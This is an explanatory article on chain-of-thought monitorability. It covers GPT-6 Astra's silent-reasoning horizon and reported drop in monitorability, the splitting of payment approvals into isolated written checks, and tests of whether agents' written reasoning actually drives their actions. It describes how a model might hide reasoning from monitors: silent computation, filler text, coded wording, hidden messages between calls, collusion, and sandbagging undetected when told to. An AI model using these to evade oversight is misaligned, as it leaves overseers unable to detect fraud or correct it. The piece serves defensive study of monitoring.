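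A reader objected that nothing in the data supported the imaginary failures. The researchers replied that a silent horizon of many hours seemed implausible when Astra still failed at much shorter puzzles, and that even a single test of 32-hour problems would bring the estimate down to 1.6 hours. They think the horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same method had given 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

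The size of the jump is therefore uncertain, but it was clearly far ahead of expectations. Think Fast had predicted, based on models released up to April 2026, that silent horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

Astra also makes better use of filler. Counting to 500 after each problem raised its score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, twice the gain Greenblatt found with Opus 4.5 on similar problems. But filler lowered its score on a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming, in one case by 14 points, so a deployer can't assume that more text always helps.

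### The dispute over Astra's design

Just before Astra's release, Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had used looped layers for part of the model, which might explain its ability to reason without writing anything. Kahn also reported that safety experts feared people would sooner lose the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning as a result. Greenblatt wrote that the use of looped layers might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. He worried mainly that developers would keep adding loops until models did nearly all their reasoning internally.

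Within hours, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave an assurance that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that the same is true of all the company's current leading models. He said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Constantin points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper in which Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure and report how well people can monitor their models.

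The reply reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the news very bad if true, but now thought that the design added only a little opaque serial depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* uses Pachocki's statement to guess that Astra loops three or four times. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research raised the concern that outsiders now find it harder to know whether OpenAI is being safe, which the reply didn't resolve.

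OpenAI agrees that Astra is harder to monitor than its earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company describing a "substantial decrease". Even a monitor that could see both Astra's reasoning and its actions did significantly worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across most output lengths. One reason is that Astra writes less reasoning, which gives the monitor less to read.

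OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, also describes an experiment in which Astra had to solve a mathematics problem in secret while working on another task. A monitor with full access always noticed. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning that it needs to write out. This supports designing decisions so that the model must write out its reasoning, at least when that reasoning is as recognisable as mathematics.

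### What better prediction does to silent reasoning

OpenAI's preferred explanation is that Astra is simply more capable. Its November study, OpenAI's attempt to trace what makes models harder to monitor, looked at pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Developers measure this skill by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

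where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it gave four successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, its perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

The study linked lower perplexity after pretraining, which means better prediction, to better silent reasoning. It treats silent reasoning ability as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, because a model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning out. Its other proxy was a model's control over what its chain of thought contains, which increased with reinforcement learning and with training on model-written text.

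Prediction and silent reasoning improve together, plausibly because people often write down results without the working. If a page contains "17 × 24 =", the model can predict the next token well only if it works out 408 in one forward pass or remembers it. The same is true of a detective story that names the murderer or a report that states a total. Training on any such passage rewards the model for doing in one pass what the writer did in several steps.

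draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two are strongly correlated, and urges all leading developers to publish how their models' silent horizons change with perplexity. This would help deployers, who could then see some of the change coming. It also means that silent reasoning is likely to keep improving even if every developer avoids loops, because better prediction is one of the main things they are all trying to achieve.

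### Why depth and silent skill can come apart

If Pachocki's statement is accurate, each of OpenAI's current leading models has between half and twice the depth of GPT-4, so Astra is at most four times as deep as any of the others. But AISI's figure for Astra's silent reasoning is nearly seven times the figure for the best earlier model. Silent reasoning ability can therefore grow considerably faster than depth, which makes a developer's assurance about depth a poor guide to how much a model can do without writing.

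The loops may still have made a difference. On a task with a parallel shortcut, such as following a chain of owners, three extra rounds of computation can be enough to follow a chain eight times as long. A modest increase in depth might therefore greatly improve performance on some tasks, particularly if training taught the model to use the extra depth. The lookup and causal reasoning tests, where Astra improved so much, may be tasks of this kind.

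Tomek Korbak, the position paper's lead author, who was at OpenAI when Astra came out, attributed the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in architecture. The November study slightly complicates that view because it found that some changes in architecture do improve silent reasoning. Both can be right if Astra's loops contributed little or nothing to its silent reasoning. Only OpenAI could settle this, for instance by training two versions of a smaller model on the same data, one with loops and one without, and publishing their silent scores.

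The remaining explanation, memorised test problems, could account for part of the rise, but probably not most of it. Astra also improved on abstract puzzles and lookup chains. Filler raised its score by 12 points, and would have helped little if the model had merely remembered the answers to mathematics problems. Better pretraining most likely caused much of the rise, with an unknown contribution from the loops.

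A rise this large in one generation means deployers need to test each new model, even if they don't know what caused the rise.

### Why mathematics may mislead

Researchers like mathematics because its answers are short and easy to check. But a model's silent horizon in mathematics may be very different from its horizon on the decision that a deployer cares about. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives separate estimates for some of its tests:

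| Task | Astra's silent time horizon |
|---|---|
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 15 seconds |
| Crosswords | 28 seconds |
| Sudoku | 1.5 minutes |
| Turning a request into a computer command | 13 minutes |
| Competition mathematics | 24 minutes |
| Spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions | 2.6 hours |

The longest horizon is more than 600 times the shortest. Some of the gap probably comes from measuring the horizons in human time. A person may need hours to read a long record of an agent's actions, but a transformer reads all of it in parallel and may then need only a few serial steps to notice what is wrong. Less of the work in solving Sudoku and KenKen can be done in parallel.

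Reviewing a payment resembles both kinds of task. Accountants spend most of their time reading contracts and delivery records, which the agent can do at once. Working out what a chain of conditions implies may be closer to Sudoku. An hour of accountancy could therefore be well within what Astra can do without writing anything, or well beyond it, depending on how much of the hour is spent reading. Greenblatt thinks mathematics is especially serial compared with other mental work. If he is right, a horizon measured on mathematics will often understate what the model can do silently in other decisions, and a deployer who relies on it will be too confident that the model has to write out its reasoning.

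General ability varies by subject too. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports figures from the research group Epoch AI. Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A company that looked only at mathematics could therefore worry about the wrong model, though these scores don't measure silent reasoning.

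The best test uses the decision itself. For the payment agent, the company could give the model real files from past years and ask for one-word answers to the questions a fraudster would need to answer, such as which of 20 invoices the auditors are least likely to check. The company could also time its own staff on the same problems, to measure how long people take instead of relying on a model's guess.

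### Setting a safety margin

Suppose the company has done this and found a silent horizon of 3.2 minutes, as in the example with the 80 problems. The model might still silently work out a harmful plan that would take a person 4 minutes, even though that is longer than the horizon, since it solved 40% of the 4-minute problems. The company needs to know how long a problem must be before the model almost never solves it.

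On the example's curve, success falls to 1% at about 37 minutes, nearly 12 times the horizon. That multiple depends on how steep the curve is, and Astra's curve is very shallow. With the imaginary tests included, its 80% point is at 1.5 minutes and its 50% point is at 19 minutes. Extended to longer tasks, the same curve puts the 10% point at about 16 hours and the 1% point at more than 50 days. It isn't believable that Astra can silently do 50 days of work one time in a hundred. The curve is shallow at least partly because it combines tasks as different as KenKen and spotting sabotage, so a margin taken from it would be meaningless. A narrow test on one kind of decision is likely to give a more useful curve.

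Even a 1% success rate may be too high. If an agent tried a silent fraud on each of 500 payments a year, with a 1% chance of success each time, it would almost certainly succeed at least once. A risk estimate should also include lucky guesses, because a fraud that succeeds by luck costs just as much. Researchers usually subtract the score that a model would get by guessing, which makes sense for measuring skill.

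The company should then allow for measurement error. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes, with a 95% interval from less than 1 minute to 62 minutes, so the upper end was about 20 times the estimate. Suppose the company's own test is much more precise, and doubling the 37 minutes is enough. If filler adds as much as it did for Opus 4.5, the company should multiply by another 1.3, which gives about 95 minutes. If the margin must also hold after a change of model, it needs a further factor of 7 to cover a jump like the one AISI measured, which brings the total to about 11 hours.

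These factors are illustrative, and the result still assumes that the model performed as well as it could in the test. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without its monitors noticing. Any measured horizon is therefore a minimum, and better prompts or more filler may raise it.

The 11 hours would also have to be serial work on the quickest route to the harm, done by someone who already knows what the model knows. Reading time and work that several people could share don't count. If the company tests every new model before using it, it can drop the factor of 7 and look for a plan that needs about an hour and a half of such work. Few decisions about a single payment need that much, and approving a bad invoice still needs none.

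## Splitting a decision into written steps

Splitting a decision into smaller steps is called decomposition. For example, instead of asking a model whether to approve an invoice, a company can have an ordinary program ask it a series of small questions, such as how many pumps the warehouse accepted. A rule in the program then decides from the written answers whether to release the money, so the model can't approve a bad invoice with one word.

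The program sends each question to the model in a separate call. When a call ends, the program keeps the written answer and discards the network's internal numbers. Unless the service has hidden memory that links calls, the next call receives only the text the program copies into its prompt.

Splitting a decision across calls forces the model to write because the next call would otherwise lack the information. In one long call, the model has to write only when its layers run out, and better models can do more before that happens. Suppose the payment agent must trace an owner through 16 holding companies. A model that sees all 16 links might combine them in a few rounds of internal computation, without writing anything. If each call sees only one company's entry in the register, the model can't skip the writing, because the program can't fetch the ninth entry until a call has named the ninth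 company.

The model can still reason silently inside each call, so a careful design has to work even if nobody can tell how any single call reached its answer.

### Workers who never see the whole problem

The idea predates the models that now use it. In 2018 Ought, a non-profit research organisation, gave talks about a project called factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* is about whether people can solve difficult problems by combining small contributions from workers who have little context about the overall problem. It starts from what one person with a computer can do in 15 minutes, which is enough time to look up facts and do calculations but not to learn an unfamiliar field of physics.

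Paul Christiano, a member of Ought's board, was developing a way to train models on similar lines. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, a method for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. It builds a training signal by combining solutions to easier subproblems. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a simple version, in which a person answers a question with the model's help and the developers train the model to imitate the result. They then repeat the process with the improved model.

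The imitation step is a drawback for someone who wants to read the reasoning. The person's smaller questions are visible at first, but a model that learns to produce the final answer directly may no longer need them. Decomposition protects a deployer only if the deployed model still works in separate steps.

In 2022 Ought argued for supervising a system's process instead of its outcomes. One of its examples is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help someone. The system checks whether each study addresses the question, was a randomised trial and has a low enough risk of bias, then discards the studies that fail. People can judge each step without waiting to see whether the supplements work. Ought also argued that a system trained on outcomes will eventually learn to game the outcome measures.

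The post also warned of an opposing pressure to train all the parts of a system together. Doing so almost always improves the final score, but it soon changes what the parts mean. A reader doubted that anyone running such a system would resist that pressure. If a company trained its payment checks on how often the finance department was satisfied with the final decision, a "yes" to "Did someone confirm the new account?" could come to mean "pay this one". Training each check only on whether its own answer is correct would be safer.

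### Breaking questions up in 2023

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared ordinary chains of thought with two methods of splitting a question into subquestions. They tested a model from the Claude 1.3 generation on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. One question was whether the bands The Shins and Paramore formed in that order. The model could split this into subquestions about when each band formed, then compare 1996 with 2004. In one method, the model wrote and answered the subquestions in a single call. In the other, it answered each subquestion in a separate call.

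| Measure | Ordinary CoT | Subquestions in one call | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake was added to the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The researchers tested whether the model used its written reasoning by adding a mistake to one step and having the model rewrite everything after it. With an ordinary chain of thought, the final answer usually stayed the same, which suggests that the model relied on the text less than it appeared to. The answer changed about three times as often when the model split the question into subquestions.

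The wrong suggestions are more relevant to a payment agent, because the model never mentioned them in its reasoning. Answering subquestions within one call made the model more susceptible to these suggestions, while answering each subquestion in a separate call made it much less susceptible. The benefit seems to come from separating the calls rather than from the question-and-answer format, since a call that receives only the question "When did The Shins form?" doesn't see which answer the user prefers.

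The last call did receive the original question along with the subanswers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the model could then ignore subanswers that didn't fit its bias, which may explain some of the remaining 9.2 points. Separate calls also made the model less accurate, partly because it sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without their context. The percentages come from one old model and fairly easy questions, so they are a poor guide to current models, though newer models also can't be swayed by text they don't receive.

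### Reasoning that a program carries out

Another approach has the model write its reasoning as a computer program, which an ordinary interpreter then runs. *PAL* (2022) introduced a well-known version for word problems. For the pumps, the program might multiply the 288 that the warehouse accepted by the contract price of €4,200, giving €1,209,600. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers tested the method on 13 kinds of reasoning task, and it outperformed much larger models of the time, scoring 72% on a standard set of school mathematics problems. The survey notes that the model then only has to break the problem into executable steps.

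The code is guaranteed to determine the answer, since the interpreter computed the answer by running it. A monitor has to check the code itself, because the interpreter ignores the plain-English comments in PAL's programs. A comment could read "use the contract price" above a line that uses a higher one.

The model could also write a valid program that only prints "approve". A company can prevent this by having its staff write the program and letting the model supply only the values.

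Some steps can't be written as code. *Chain of Code* (2023) handles them by having the model act as the interpreter. For example, when the program calls a function that detects sarcasm, the model states the result. The method scored 84% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, 12 points more than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. In a payment program, the model would use this method to judge whether a delivery note looks altered. The surrounding code shows how the program uses that judgement, but not how the model reached it.

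### A million written moves

The longest test of separate calls used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player must move a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) report in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that leading reasoning models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with only five or six disks.

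The system used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and made separate calls for every move. In each call, the model received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to write the next move and the resulting position in a fixed format. The program then passed these on to the next call. The system completed the puzzle without error.

Voting made this possible. For each move, the program kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

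1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Raising this probability to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of completing the whole puzzle. If each call were wrong 1% of the time, a lead of three votes would give a 34% chance of a perfect solution, and a lead of four would give 99%. GPT-4.1 mini was wrong far less often, and a lead of three was enough.

The program also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. About 10% of replies beyond roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. Discarding long or misformatted replies reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. The model still had unusual trouble with a few moves, one of which took 18 rounds of voting.

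This is strong evidence that a model can complete a very long computation through short written answers. But the researchers supplied the strategy, and every move had one correct answer, which is rarely true of business decisions. Meyerson and colleagues also argue, plausibly but without testing it, that such narrow steps would be easier to audit and would make it harder for agents to collude.

### More recent evidence on isolation

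Combining several checks in one call can shorten the reasoning that a monitor can read. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave models hard problems either alone or with other material. When a message contained two Olympiad mathematics problems instead of one, Gemini 3 Flash's average reasoning fell from 23,090 to 13,653 tokens per problem, and its accuracy fell from 82.8% to 67.0%. In other tests, where the extra material was irrelevant text or an earlier problem, the models found a first answer only slightly sooner but did much less checking afterwards.

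Isolation also prevents some shortcuts. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had all the earlier working in context with models that solved each subproblem in its own context and passed back only the answer. With enough data, the full-context models did about as well on problems like those in training, but they collapsed on problems that were only modestly longer, while the isolated models remained accurate. A model with full context can learn, for example, to copy an intermediate value that happened to equal the final answer in training. Similarly, a model checking a payment might learn to pass a step because the earlier steps passed.

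But cutting context can also do harm. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that agents' success fell with each additional step, and fell faster when the researchers limited the context. This may be because an agent's history can include details that matter later, whereas in the Towers of Hanoi the current position contains everything the next move requires.

Whether dividing work among agents helps also depends on the type of task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of dividing the work in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The best arrangement did 80.8% better than a single agent in financial analysis, but every arrangement did 39% to 70% worse at planning a sequence of actions. Checking a payment involves financial analysis, but its steps depend on one another as they do in planning, so a company would have to test its own design.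 None of these studies shows whether splitting a decision makes harmful reasoning easier to see.

### Twenty-four questions about one invoice

Suppose a supplier invoices a company €1,209,600 for 288 pumps. The company replaces the single approval with 24 checks, in four stages of six. Most of the checks need the answer to an earlier one. The table gives one example from each stage.

| Stage | Example of a check | What the call sees | Permitted answers |
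|---|---|---|---|
| What arrived | How many of the 300 pumps did the warehouse accept? | Delivery note and inspection record | A whole number |
| What the company owes | Which price band applies to 288 pumps? | The contract's price clause | One of five codes |
| Whether the invoice matches | Which lines charge for anything other than 288 pumps? | The invoice without the supplier's name | Line numbers or "none" |
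| Where the money goes | Could employee 4471 confirm account changes on 3 March? | The list of who held which powers | "Yes", "no" or "unclear" |

**Size of each step.** A bookkeeper could answer most of these questions in a few minutes, which is within the silent time horizon of the best models. The company should therefore assume that in each call the model can answer the question, and work out anything else the call's documents imply, without writing any reasoning. A question is small enough if someone can check the answer against a document without trusting the model's explanation, which is possible for the question about employee 4471 but not for "Is this supplier trustworthy?"

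Steps this small are hardly needed for reliability. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that putting m steps in each call multiplies the cost of voting by about 1/p^(m−1), where p is the chance of getting a step right, because the whole sequence of answers has to match. With a 1% error rate per step, the cost is 1.3 times as high for 24 steps and 23,000 times as high for 1,000 steps. For a single payment, the main reason to split the decision is to make it readable.

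The model call that checks employee 4471's powers needs only an employee number and a date. If the call doesn't include the supplier's name or the amount, a preference for that supplier can't influence the answer. Some documents will still reveal the supplier, for instance because only one company sells that type of pump.

Limiting each call to a fixed set of answers makes votes easy to compare, which is also why *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) divides tasks into small units. Fixed answers also leave little room for hidden messages between calls. A choice among "yes", "no" and "unclear" carries at most 1.6 bits, whereas 500 tokens of free text could carry up to 8,500. But nobody can audit a bare "yes", so each call should also record the page and line that support its answer. The program can show this record to the monitor without passing it to the next call.

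**Who combines the answers.** If a model reads the 24 answers and writes the verdict, the decision again comes down to one word. Fixed code avoids this by releasing the money only if every condition is met. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) offers a way to state the advantage. Let P be the prompt, C the written reasoning and A the answer. In faithful reasoning, information from the prompt reaches the answer only through the text, so that

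I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.

In words, once you know the text, you learn almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt. If C is the set of 24 written answers and A is the program's decision, the quantity is exactly zero, because the program reads only those answers. The answers could still be false, or the model could have given them for bad reasons.

The list of questions should also be fixed, because a model that chooses the questions for a payment can leave out the one about the bank account. Newer systems such as *Recursive Language Models* (2025) instead let the model decide how to divide a task and when to call itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a small model working this way beat a larger one on difficult tests with long documents.

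### What voting adds and where it stops helping

If each check has a 1% chance of error and the errors are independent, all 24 are correct with probability 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. About one payment in five would have at least one mistaken check. If the invoice is sound, most mistakes would only delay the payment, because the program pays only when every condition is met.

Now suppose the program asks each question three times and takes the majority answer. A check then fails only if at least two of the three calls are wrong, which has a probability of

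3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

All 24 checks are now correct about 99.3% of the time, using 72 calls instead of 24. Under the rule from the Towers of Hanoi, the program stops as soon as one answer is two votes ahead. This raises the figure to about 99.8% and takes only about 49 calls on average, because the first two answers to a check usually agree.

These figures hold only if the calls make independent mistakes. Suppose that half the time all three calls for a check interpret the document the same way, so they are all right or all wrong. The chance of error per check is then about 0.5%, and all 24 checks are correct only 88% of the time. Using 101 votes per check instead of three would raise this to just 89%.

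Shared errors on this scale are realistic. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much the result of a vote varies when the voters' errors are correlated. It implies that N votes with an average correlation of ρ are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between different small models on rough numerical estimates. At that level, 30 votes are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and three are worth about 1.4.

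Factual questions can have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

Mistakes also spread from one check to the next. If an early check reports 300 accepted pumps instead of 288, every later call that uses the number may reason correctly and still be wrong, and a vote among those calls will confirm the mistake. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that one invented fact can become an accepted premise in this way. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that as tasks get longer, reliability falls faster than it would if errors were independent. The company should therefore measure how often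 whole payments go through correctly instead of estimating it as 0.99²⁴.

A simple majority may not be the best rule either, since a wrong payment costs far more than a delay. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) studied 174,384 yes-or-no votes by 28 models. Adjusting the number of votes needed for approval, instead of always using a majority, reduced the cost of errors by about 16%. The company could require all three calls to agree before a check passes. If each call has a 1% chance of missing a fault and errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is one in a million. But about half of all sound invoices would receive at least one objection, and a person would have to review them.

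A vote among three copies of a model offers little protection if the model favours a supplier, because all three will probably favour the same one. Using models from different developers may help, though their errors are often correlated too. Where a database already holds the answer, as it may for employee 4471's powers, the program can look it up without using a model.

### Harm that survives the split

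If an invoice's only fault is an unauthorised change of bank account, one false "yes" may still be enough to release the money. Writing it takes no more reasoning than writing "approve" did, but a monitor can check the false answer against the particular document it contradicts. An invoice for an invented delivery would be harder to get approved, because several model calls would have to produce consistent false answers without being able to communicate with each other.

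Other frauds can get through even if every model call answers truthfully. Suppose someone splits a €1.2 million purchase into five invoices of €240,000 to stay below the limit for a full review. A call that checks only one invoice can't detect the pattern. Limiting the information each call gets makes it harder for calls to collude, but also harder for them to detect that something is wrong. The company would need another check that looks at all recent payments to the same supplier.

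Some judgements are also hard to split into steps. A person might find a price rise reasonable during a shortage but suspicious when it comes with a new bank account and an unusually friendly email. Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important problems are hard to split this way. A final model call could check the whole file for anything odd, but the model may again be able to make that choice in one forward pass. The company can limit the damage by letting this call stop a payment but never release one. A biased or careless answer could then delay a good payment or miss a bad one, but it couldn't override a failed check.

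### A puzzle that has nothing to do with the payment

Leaving the approval as it is and making the agent solve a long sequential puzzle first would be much less work, but the agent's written steps would all be about the puzzle rather than the approval. The company could ensure that the agent has to write many steps by choosing a puzzle that no current model can solve silently, such as working out the output of a very deep circuit.

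This reaches only Level 1 in Bürger and colleagues' terms, because the agent needs its CoT to solve the puzzle but not to favour a supplier. Making the solution a password for releasing the money doesn't help, because an honest agent and a dishonest one would write the same steps to find it. A checksum of the invoice has the same flaw, because it depends on every digit but not on why the agent wants to pay.

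Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the agent solves the puzzle equally often in honest and fraudulent cases. After reading a perfect solution, the monitor should still put the chance of fraud at one in 1,000. Now suppose that the monitor instead compares the 24 answers with the documents, and finds a contradiction in 80% of fraudulent payments and 1% of honest ones. When it finds one, the chance of fraud rises to

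(0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 7.4%.

That is 74 times the original figure, which is high enough to justify a phone call before sending €1.2 million. These rates are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on them. Required text helps a monitor only if honest and dishonest agents tend to write different text.

The puzzle could even make oversight worse. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) shows that some models can use filler for silent computation, and the puzzle could act as that filler. If the puzzle also shortens the agent's other reasoning, as a second problem did in tests by Rodionov and colleagues, the monitor will have more text to read but less of it about the invoice.

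## Testing whether the written reasoning does the work

A company that has split a payment decision into written steps still has to find out whether its agent's actions depend on what the agent writes. To do this, it has to change the text and see whether the action changes. Reading the text isn't enough, because a model can write a sound argument for something it would have done anyway.

Lanham and colleagues introduced several tests of this kind in 2023. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and collected 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. A company can run the same tests on its own agent, beginning with the simplest.

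### Removing the reasoning and cutting it short

In the first test, the agent must act without writing any reasoning. If it usually finds the correct sum owed when it writes out its reasoning, and hardly ever when it doesn't, it probably relies on the written reasoning to find the sum. The sum is a better test than the verdict, which the agent can easily guess.

The agent might also do worse without its written reasoning because it isn't used to answering immediately, or because it has lost the extra parallel computation that any text allows. To check for the second cause, the company can replace the reasoning with filler of the same length. If the agent does as well with filler as with its reasoning, it didn't need the reasoning's content.

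The company should compare individual decisions as well as the overall score, because written reasoning can change many answers without making them much more accurate. When Lanham and colleagues tested a model on a set of logic questions, writing out the reasoning raised its accuracy only from 42% to 43% but changed many of its answers.

The second test stops the reasoning after each sentence and makes the agent answer from what it has written so far. The table below shows some of the 2023 results. Its last two columns are averages over all the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

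| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Answer changed when cut short | Answer changed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| General knowledge | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

If the agent's decision depends on its reasoning, cutting the reasoning off early should often change the decision. If the decision is settled after 3 of 40 sentences, the other 37 didn't determine it, but they may still have had a purpose. For example, when an agent checks its sum and finds no error, that check would have mattered if the sum had been wrong. The test files should therefore include some in which a late check ought to find an error.

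### Changing one stated result

The third test alters an intermediate result and lets the agent continue. In an example from Lanham and colleagues, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning. The model used the altered figure to calculate 6% instead of 7.2%, found that 6% wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

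The test is stricter when the tester knows exactly what the new answer should be. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Breaking the Chain*, with 12 open models and four kinds of task. In one task, the model marked a chemistry answer against a list of true-or-false items and then gave a grade. The researchers flipped some of the items, so that simple arithmetic gave a different grade, and asked the model to grade the answer again.

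The models often failed to follow the edits. In a fact-checking task, their verdicts agreed with their own checklists about 72% of the time on average, but agreed both before and after an edit only about 49% of the time. The largest drop was in tracing what a computer program does, where a model with 235 billion parameters fell from 74% to 16%. The program was still in its prompt, so the model probably worked out the result from there rather than from the edited trace. Agreement between text and answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer depends on the text. *RFEval* (2026) likewise counts reasoning as faithful only if it is consistent with the answer and changing it has an effect.

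Telling the models to trust the edited text had mixed results. But when the models had to pass their checklist to a program that computed the verdict, the drop shrank to less than 3 percentage points in most cases. Some of that improvement follows from the setup, since the model only has to copy the list correctly. The result is still good evidence for letting fixed code combine the written answers in a payment check.

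Somov and colleagues also found that models followed edits that introduced an error more readily than edits that corrected one. An employee who fixes a wrong figure in the agent's reasoning can't assume the decision will change to match.

### Forty decisions out of a hundred

Suppose the company takes 100 sound payments that the agent approved. In each, the agent's written reasoning states how many items the warehouse accepted. The tester lowers that figure, so the invoice now charges for more items than were accepted, and lets the agent continue. The agent rejects 40 of the payments, as it should given the lower figure, and approves the other 60.

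The tester first needs to know how many of the 40 the agent would have rejected anyway. Suppose it rejects 5 when it continues from the unaltered text. The edit then accounts for at least 35 of the 40 rejections, provided it never made the agent approve a payment it would otherwise have rejected. With only 100 payments, the true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 50%.

The 40 rejections show that the agent can use a figure it finds in its written reasoning. But it might have worked out the same figure silently without the text, so only the first test, which is run without any written reasoning, addresses whether the agent needed it.

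Nor do the 60 approvals show that the agent ignored its reasoning. The tester has to read what the agent wrote after the edit, and might find this:

| What happened after the edit | Payments | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reread the delivery note, wrote the correct figure and approved | 20 | The text may still be doing the work, and a monitor can see the correction |
| Another sentence still gave the original figure, and the agent used that | 10 | The edit was incomplete |
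| The contract allowed payment before delivery, so the figure didn't matter | 5 | The payment was unsuitable for the test |
| The agent kept the altered figure to the end and approved anyway | 25 | Something other than the stated figure probably determined the action |

Only the last 25 are a clear warning. The agent may have counted the items silently from the delivery note, settled on approval before it started writing, or made a mistake in comparing the numbers. Repeating the test without the delivery note in the prompt would help separate these explanations. If the agent then rejects the payments, it was probably getting the figure from the note.

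The company should also run each payment several times, because a rate of 40% could mean that the agent always follows its text on 40% of the payments and never on the rest, or that it has a 40% chance of following it on every payment. In the first case, the company could look for what those 40% have in common.

In the 25 worrying cases, the written reasoning implies a rejection but the model approves the payment. A program could block any payment where the reasoning and the action disagree. If fixed code makes the decision from the written answers, as in the design with 24 checks, they can't disagree, and the action should follow the altered figure whenever that figure matters to the decision.

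Agents might also behave differently if they notice an edit and suspect a test. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave four open models reasoning that had a 50% chance of containing a change, and warned them that it might. In most tests, the models' guesses were at best modestly better than chance. On two of the three question sets, most results were no better than chance even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning. Without the warning, the models consistently performed at chance.

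Closed models may be better at this, but Napa and colleagues couldn't test them because the providers don't let users supply a partly written CoT. The same restriction stops a company from editing a closed model's reasoning within a call. The company can still edit what passes between calls, because its own program writes the earlier answers into each new prompt.

### Rewording, and writing on from a chosen sentence

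The fourth test rewords the reasoning without changing its meaning to check whether the choice of words carries hidden information. For example, an agent might write "goods received" for suppliers it favours and "delivery accepted" for the rest. Lanham and colleagues had a second model reword the reasoning without seeing the question, and accuracy barely changed.

An agent that ignores its written reasoning would also pass this test, so the result is useful only alongside the previous one. If changing a figure changes the action but rewording the text doesn't, the action probably depends on the text's meaning. If rewording does change the action, the company should first check that the new wording didn't drop a detail, such as the word "partial" before "delivery".

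The fifth test, resampling, has the model write the replacement text, because it might never have written what a tester adds by hand. The tester deletes a chosen sentence and everything after it, then has the model continue from that point many times. If the agent approves the payment in 90% of continuations after writing "The missing signature is a formality", but in only 40% when it writes something different there, the sentence matters to the decision.

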